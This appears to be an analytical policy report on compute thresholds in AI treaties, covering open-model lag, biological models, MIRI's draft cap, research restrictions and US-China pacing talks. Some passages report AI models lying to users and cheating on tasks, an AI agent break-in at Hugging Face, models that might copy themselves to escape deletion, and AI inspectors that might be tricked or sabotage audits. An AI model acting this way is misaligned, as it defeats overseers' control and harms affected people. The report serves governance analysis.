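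The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally include them in its training data, which can raise its score. CAISI found a similar contrast when it tested GLM-5.2. The model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, slightly above the 90.9% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Private tests are probably the better guide to misuse, because an attacker needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems.

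Average scores can also make an open model look safer than it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on the same simulated network attack as AISI's earlier study. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and someone with cheap access to a model can try many times. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected real one, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

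### The lag in compute

The gap between open and closed models is smaller in ability than in training compute. Epoch AI's data include training compute estimates for eight open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026, all between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's price for compute, each would have cost about $4 million to $6 million to train. The table pairs three of them with earlier closed models that had similar scores on Epoch AI's index.

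| Open model | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Earlier closed model | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 6 months |

The open models used about 8, 120 and 11 times less compute than their closed counterparts. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and outside estimates for closed models can be several times too high. These ratios do not measure algorithmic progress, since the closed developers may have used more compute than they needed. Even so, each closed model in the table was above the EU's threshold, while the open model that roughly matched its performance within six months was below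 it. A threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability can easily miss a later open model that makes that ability widely available.

Necessity may explain some of the difference, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation may also contribute. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If open developers depend on distillation, closed companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking attempts to copy their models through ordinary customer accounts.

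### What the lag gives defenders

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open equivalent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach similar ability between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that it could not tell from its measurements whether open models would repeat this jump.

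A few months may be enough to fix a program but not to get the fix installed everywhere. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. There was also a wave of critical software vulnerabilities that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees the strain on security teams as a sign that people are finding and fixing flaws, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

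Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic the article also quotes, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

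The same lag helps defenders less in biology, because new vaccines, treatments and stockpiles generally take longer to prepare than software repairs. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so the lag in biology may be shorter than four to seven months.

### Specialised biological models

Biology poses another problem for a compute threshold, because some of the most useful biological models need very little compute. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A general threshold high enough to exempt ordinary language models would therefore miss these tools. For this reason, Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

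Well-known models fall on both sides of that threshold. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, which at ordinary utilisation comes to roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 times the threshold. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 times the threshold. All three models are far below the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

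These figures measure each model's training compute, not how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good proxy for specialised tools like AlphaFold 2, because data quality matters much more to their abilities and there is little research on how they scale. They think a threshold could make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but the evidence there is also thin.

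A lower threshold would soon become impractical. At MIRI's price, 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 and a run the size of AlphaFold 2's about $3,000, so regulators would have to supervise many university laboratories and small companies, most of them doing ordinary medical research. The order's wording also left room for evasion, because a developer could keep biological sequences just under half of the training data and argue that the much higher general threshold applied.

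MIRI's draft leaves room for exemptions for activities such as medical technology. Such exemptions may be sensible in a treaty about superintelligence, but in a treaty about misuse they could cover exactly the models that need attention. For biology, controls that do not depend on compute look more promising, such as limits on who may use the most sensitive tools. Executive Order 14110 also called for a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which can help regardless of which model a customer has used.

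### Early warning or control over release

The main argument for a compute threshold is that it gives defenders more time to prepare. The leading developers' head start already provides some warning, and a threshold lengthens it by identifying those developers before training begins. Suppose a company notifies a regulator, trains a model for three months and tests it for two, and an open model matches it five months after release. Defenders who hear of the plan at the start have ten months to prepare, instead of five. Rules about release cannot provide that extra time, and they come too late if thieves copy the weights during testing. A cap on training compute offers more protection, because models above the cap are never trained and so cannot be stolen, leaked or distilled.

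Controls on access, release and deployment address misuse more directly, because misuse depends on who can use a model rather than on how much compute went into it. Regulators can base these controls on tests of the finished model, so they can cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train and exempt a large one that is harmless. A company can also give trusted defenders access first. Testing a model before its weights become public is the last chance to prevent their spread, and it can preserve most of the benefits of open models. For example, a rule against publishing models with proven dangerous abilities would not affect a tool Mozilla describes that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a connection.

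But release controls fail if a single capable developer ignores them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so US rules alone would leave them available. US policy also leaves gaps at home. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban on open weights and decided against it, and according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models. A treaty could fill these gaps. Violations would be easy to notice because the weights would be public, but they would be impossible to reverse. A secret training run is much harder to detect, but inspectors who find one in time can still stop it.

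Regulators should therefore prevent misuse mainly by controlling release, and use a compute threshold to decide which models to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers choose thresholds to suit a clearly stated goal. If the goal is to catch open models before publication, the threshold has to be well below the frontier. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered all eight open models in Epoch AI's data, whereas the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have missed them all. Regulators could also require tests for any model, whatever its training compute, that scores close to one they have already found dangerous on a few inexpensive benchmarks. A cap is easier to justify for harms that defenders could not prepare for within the lag, but it would have to take effect before anyone published a model capable of causing them.

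## Thresholds for preventing loss of control

Controls on release do little to prevent loss of control, because an AI system could escape human control before its developer releases it. The case for forbidding the largest training runs is therefore stronger in a treaty to prevent loss of control than in one to prevent misuse. But nobody knows how much compute would produce an uncontrollable system, and three leading proposals for a cap differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

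### Why the limit has to come before training

Most arms treaties can still be useful after a few failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably limited the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If such a system escaped control, the danger would be the same whether a criminal, a careless company or a well-meaning government had trained it.

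A permit system would have to be almost perfect to meet this standard. If each approved training run had an independent 1% chance of ending in loss of control, the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs would be about 39%.

Training a model and then deciding whether it is safe to keep is also riskier than it sounds. *The Closing Window* explains that states can restrain training much more easily than the use of a finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so many such models would fit on the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. (Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would be slightly too big.)

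A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a model. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and someone could have taken a copy before the order to delete. If the model could also copy itself to new servers, even drastic measures might fail. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses.

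The same paper describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can operate without human help. The term "catastrophically dangerous" also covers models that could help build a harmful successor. A cap would therefore have to stop AI that can automate AI research, even if that AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

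### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, is the most detailed proposal for such a cap. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no approval. The agreement would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop developers from greatly improving existing models.

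To get approval, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

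The post-training limit would affect some methods much more than others. Preference training like that of Tülu 405B would fall far below it. DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit, so the draft would forbid anyone from repeating it on an existing model. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could try to split a large run into many small ones, each below the level that needs approval.

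Either leading country can veto most decisions, so dangerous exceptions and tighter rules are both difficult to approve. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Inspecting a suspected secret site also requires both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on the inspectors already at declared sites.

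A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same thresholds but gives these decisions to a council of 15 states. A majority could order an inspection, which is better suited to a treaty that must prevent every secret project. This version is weaker in other ways, because a two-thirds vote could allow training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, and a developer could start a run in the monitored range if the agency had not responded within 30 days.

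### Why MIRI's cap is below existing models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not think these models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it worried that the best of them might be close to having some dangerous abilities. It set the cap lower to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

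The agreement would take time to negotiate, and MIRI imagined that it would start one to two years later. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would be equivalent to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, less than half of what GPT-4 used. At sixtyfold a year, the highest published estimate, it would be equivalent to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the outside estimate for GPT-4.5. The margin is comfortable if progress is slow, but progress at the fastest estimated rate would use up nearly all of it.

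Scher and colleagues describe the cap as slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art, citing DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 was unusually efficient, and outside estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at about 500 times the cap.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's draft is milder because owners could keep using models trained with more compute than the cap allows.

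Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and the agreement would harm industry and financial markets. Governments could also abuse their new powers over computing and research.

### Two other proposals for a cap

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had also proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil, would require safeguards from 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^21 operations in less than four days, so the rules would apply to many university laboratories.

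Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's about finished models. It bans possessing and using models above the cap, as well as developing them, so it would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they need.

However, the treaty's definition of FLOP could make the cap almost useless. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation in a modern training run. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

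*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP and would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre wrote that 10^27 FLOP was more than any existing model had used. If the outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, that model had already used about four times the cap, but if the estimate is five times too high, it was just under the cap.

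The speed limit is meant to restrain groups of connected AI systems as well as single models, but it would still allow very large groups. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so at the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, a million connected copies could each produce 50 tokens a second. The speed limit alone would therefore not prevent a server farm with a million digital geniuses, which Aguirre argues society does not need.

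| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| Lower threshold (FLOP) | 10^21, safeguards | 10^22, approval and monitoring | 10^25, reporting |
| Additional compute limit | None | 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system |
| Use of existing models above the cap | Banned | Allowed | Banned, though Aguirre knew of none |
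| Research on better algorithms | No limits | Monitored or banned | No general limits |

Aguirre also counts more kinds of compute toward a model's total, including the compute used to prepare its data, train any larger model that taught it, and produce its answers. A developer therefore could not avoid the cap by distilling a forbidden model into a small one. The wider count does not explain why Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, because it would add very little for a model trained once on human-written text.

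The gap exists mainly because the caps serve different purposes. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit would not prevent disruptive human-level AI unless it was quite low, and would use liability and licensing to prevent that. Companies would be liable for any harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, even if nobody could prove negligence. MIRI's draft has no comparable licensing system for large models, so its cap has to prevent the development of AI that could automate research.

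Liability is a weak safeguard against loss of control, because there may be no court left to award damages afterwards. Aguirre accepts that liability is not enough for large-scale risks and wants regulators to require proof of safety before the most dangerous systems are developed. The higher cap therefore depends on regulators being able to judge that proof. MIRI doubts that anyone can do this yet. This disagreement affects the choice of cap more than any measurement of compute does.

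### Why a cap needs limits on research

Steady algorithmic progress would make any fixed cap less effective over time, and Scher and colleagues also worry about two less predictable changes. A single breakthrough could bring years of progress at once, as the transformer did when it cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. Researchers could also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods. A sudden breakthrough would be especially dangerous because inspectors might not have time to lower the cap.

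There may be plenty of room for such improvements. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is also MIRI's cap. This does not show that a computer could learn as efficiently as a brain, but if someone discovered how to do it, a training run within the cap might be enough for human-level AI.

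MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that would help developers avoid inspection. An international office would decide whether states must ban or monitor each type of restricted research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

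Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that such a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take about 42 years to come within MIRI's cap, compared with 4.2 years at the usual threefold annual gain. The delay would probably be shorter, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. But the ban could still add more time than making the cap ten times stricter, which would add only about two years at the usual rate.

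### How inspectors might verify research limits

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a large training run. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, though five of them are preventive rather than verification in the usual sense. The measures target three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups with few resources.

Whistleblowers are Scher's first choice for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher also lists lie detectors as an option, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

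Established companies would face closer supervision. Auditors could work on site full-time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software could monitor what researchers do on their work computers. AI systems could check the company's code for forbidden methods without showing it to foreign inspectors. But someone would have to make sure that these systems were competent, could not be tricked, and were not sabotaging the inspection.

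The most practical check may be on approved training runs. MIRI's draft already gives inspectors the code for every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could look for methods not on the approved list. This would make it harder to use a secret discovery in a declared data centre, but it would not reveal undeclared data centres.

The number of people to monitor depends on who could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring a few thousand specialists is plausible, but it might miss an outsider with a new approach.

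Small experiments are another weakness. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed less compute than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher points out that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need larger and more visible tests to confirm them. This helps less under a cap, because someone who wants to train a dangerous model within the limit only needs ideas that work at 10^24 FLOP or below, and can test them with much less compute than frontier companies use.

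### If AI systems do the research

MIRI's draft exempts existing models from the cap because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could contribute much to developing superintelligence. By mid-2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. That could make interviews and whistleblowers less useful, since they help only while people do much of the research.

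If existing AI models could do AI research, a data centre could use them for it while appearing to answer customers' questions. Copies of such a model would be easy to make and hard to find, especially if it were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

Automation would also make some monitoring more acceptable, because governments could record everything an AI system does without violating privacy as they would by recording everything a person does. Scher suggests checking what models are working on, or designing chips that run only approved models. Inspectors would have to apply such controls to any cluster that could run a capable AI researcher, possibly even very small ones.

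MIRI's cap is therefore much easier to defend if it starts before AI systems can do this research well. After that, states would also need to control the use of existing models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult this would be.

### Objections to the cap

The most obvious objection to the 10^24 FLOP cap is that the number is a guess. MIRI agrees and calls its choice a gamble. It is betting that nobody can train superintelligence within the cap using the methods available when the agreement begins, and that secret improvements will not make this possible with 10^22 FLOP, the most a developer can use without approval. MIRI replies that uncertainty is a reason to be cautious, just as a driver in fog should brake if there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

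The fog argument supports a low cap but not a particular number, since it could equally justify 10^23. There is better evidence for a specific number: dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP had not caused a loss-of-control catastrophe by the time MIRI chose its cap. But this evidence applies only to the methods used to train those models, so negotiators would need to test the most efficient recent models and reconsider the number just before the agreement took effect.

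A halt would also delay medical and scientific advances. Aguirre argues that specialised and carefully controlled AI could provide most of the benefits people want, and that humanity can build more powerful systems later if it learns to do so safely. MIRI's draft would preserve some of these benefits by allowing existing models and research on specific applications. But people who die during a halt lasting decades would not benefit from a cure found afterwards, and Aguirre concedes that slower medical progress is a real drawback.

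Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. This argument is strong if the risk is that high and the halt would remove most of it. It is weaker if a secret project is likely to continue, or if researchers cannot learn to control advanced AI without building more capable models. Regular reviews with clear conditions for lifting the cap would therefore be better than a halt of fixed length. MIRI suggests conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend.

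Limits on research may be harder to accept than limits on chips, because they restrict what people can study, publish and teach. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear secrets, and that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They warn that if a company did manage to control superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold enormous power. This comparison will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, but the powers over researchers would exist from the first day of the agreement either way.

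The precedents for restricting research are also mixed. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous DNA experiments, which suggests that a profession can accept narrow limits. The US government restricted cryptography through arms-export rules until 1996, but had already failed to contain RSA encryption. A research ban would probably slow progress by removing funding, jobs and open publication, but someone might still make a decisive discovery.

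Models below the cap can still behave dangerously. Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and they do not argue that this behaviour begins only above 10^24 FLOP. Their cap is meant to keep models too weak for such behaviour to become catastrophic. By monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would get some warning if smaller models were becoming more capable than expected.

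That is a reasonable answer for new models, as long as inspectors test them well and both leading countries agree to lower the cap when necessary. But it does not cover existing models, which would stay in use under the draft. An agreement signed today on MIRI's terms would not require OpenAI to stop using the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. States would need to test existing models before exempting them from the cap, and restrict any that could already evade control or do advanced AI research.

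## Thresholds for slowing a race between states

A limit meant to slow a race can help at many different compute levels, unlike a cap meant to prevent loss of control. The exact level matters less than whether it constrains both sides and whether each can verify that the other is complying.

### Why relative position matters

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for the legal and policy site Lawfare, consider the AI race misguided but explain why each side fears losing it. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser could face annihilation if war then broke out. A government that fears this will worry about any lead its rival has, even if neither side's AI is dangerous in itself.

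A simple model shows when assurance is enough to stop a race. Suppose a state rates the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds, so inspections could end this race by making each side confident enough that the other will hold back.

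Now suppose racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because the state expects a decisive advantage. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, even with perfect inspections. A treaty would also need a penalty that brings the value of racing alone below 10.

American officials have made statements that fit both versions. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. A limit that also held China back might address Johnson's concern, but it would not satisfy Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

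Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The Chinese experts it quotes think that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. Beijing may therefore be suspicious of American proposals for restraint even when they would bind both countries equally.

### What a limit on each training run restrains

A cap on each training run limits the compute behind any one model, but not the number of models a developer trains. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer that had planned one run of 10^26 could carry out 100 smaller ones instead:

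100 × 10^24 = 10^26 FLOP.

The single large run and the 100 small ones use the same total compute, so about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could finish either the large run or all the small ones in 100 days.

The cap would still hold the developer back. If avoidable prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), as in the earlier scaling-law example, each small model would have about twice the avoidable error of the large one (100^0.15 ≈ 2). Joining the small models into a mixture of experts might reduce this difference but is unlikely to eliminate it.

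However, the developer could use the 100 runs as experiments, for instance to compare different training data or model designs, and apply the results to its next model. It could also run finished models, including ones that do AI research, on as many chips as it liked. Its rival would know the maximum size of the developer's training runs, but not how quickly the developer's methods were improving.

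Those methods could preserve a lead even if both states trained at exactly the same limit. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the leader's algorithms are three times as efficient. The leader can then train a model that would take the other state 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the other state's algorithms improve threefold a year (g = 3), it will reach the leader's present level in one year. But if the leader improves at the same rate, it will have made another year's progress by then, so the lead will still be one year. For other values of g, the lead is

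log(3) / log(g) years,

or almost six months if g is 10 and about three months if g is 60.

Without the cap, a state whose algorithms were a third as efficient as the leader's could close the gap by using three times as much compute. Under the cap, it could catch up only by improving its algorithms faster than the leader does. The lead could even grow while both states obeyed the treaty. If the leader's algorithms improved fourfold a year and the other state's threefold, the leader's advantage in efficiency would rise from 3 times to about 7 times after three years. The slower state would then need about 1.8 years to reach the efficiency the leader already had.

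An equal cap on training compute would remove a lead that comes from larger training runs, because it would limit both sides to runs of the same size. Whether the cap would favor the United States or China therefore depends on where the American lead comes from. Chinese open models have roughly matched slightly older American ones with much less estimated compute, so China might do well under a cap. But distillation and errors in the estimates may explain part of the difference in compute. Companies on both sides keep some of their best methods secret, so neither government can be sure who would gain.

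### Why China might refuse

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. In the model above, such a threat would make racing less attractive to China.

This argument is most damaging to limits based on each country's current position, such as a rule that neither may use more compute than it does now. An equal cap on every training run would still favor the state with more chips, although it looks fairer. A state with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many experiments, and export controls could stop the other from catching up.

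On 16 November, three days before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reports that the best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind.

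If throttling means withholding chips, Bessent's remarks suggest that a ban on chips Chinese companies are not buying would do China little harm, but that access to better American chips could be valuable if China's own are years behind. The United States might therefore get more from offering to relax its controls than from threatening to tighten them. But relaxing them would help China catch up, which Bessent wants to avoid.

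Naval arms control is a warning about both parts of this problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships, and Japan's limit was three-fifths of the American one. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and the naval powers then competed by building many cruisers of the maximum size. A cap on the size of each training run, without a limit on total compute, would similarly encourage states to do many runs at the cap.

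### The US-China talks

American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk about AI risks, but there is no public sign that they are negotiating a compute limit. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief report from the Chinese state news agency, said the next round would take place in November.

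*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". The difference probably has no deeper meaning, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, but a treaty would need more careful definitions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

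*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September meeting. However, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

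On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected the two sides in its dialogue with China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Before the meeting, Trump vowed in a speech at the summit to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026). Yet he told NBC after the meeting that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails".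 They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

The most specific outcome on AI was the understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could give officials another occasion to discuss AI.

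Officials may have discussed a compute limit privately. It is unclear whether the new dialogue met separately in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do little to slow the race, because neither side would learn from accident reports how far ahead the other is. Sharing test methods could do more to slow the race if it led the two governments to measure capabilities the same way.

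### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Companies could also slow AI development by shifting some of their compute from improving AI to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how outsiders might verify this shift.

In the basic method, a company records everything its chips do, including who started each job, how long it took and what data it used. Because some chips are faster than others, the company converts the time into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate work that improves capabilities from other work, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. It publishes each category's share of its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures.

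Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data and using AI models inside the company to help with these tasks. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. The share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51%.

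The two kinds of limit measure different things:

| | Limit on each training run | Limit on the share for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Total operations in one run | Percentage of a company's chip-hours |
| 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP | Allowed under a cap of 10^24 | All count |
| Experiments with new algorithms | Allowed if each run is small enough | All count |
| AI models doing AI research | Do not count | Count |
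| Answers to customers | Do not count | Reported separately, with any that feed into training marked |
| Hardest judgement for inspectors | Where one run ends and the next begins | Which work improves capabilities |
| Effect of buying more chips | More runs of the same size | More research within the same percentage |

A limit on the share of research compute covers much more of the activity that drives a race than a training compute threshold does. A company could not avoid it by splitting one large run into 100 small ones or by moving its chips from training to experiments.

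The main difficulty is deciding which work improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition, and a company could label capabilities research as something else or do it on computers outside the audit. As a partial safeguard, they would have each company describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities. They think the basic method would not be robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

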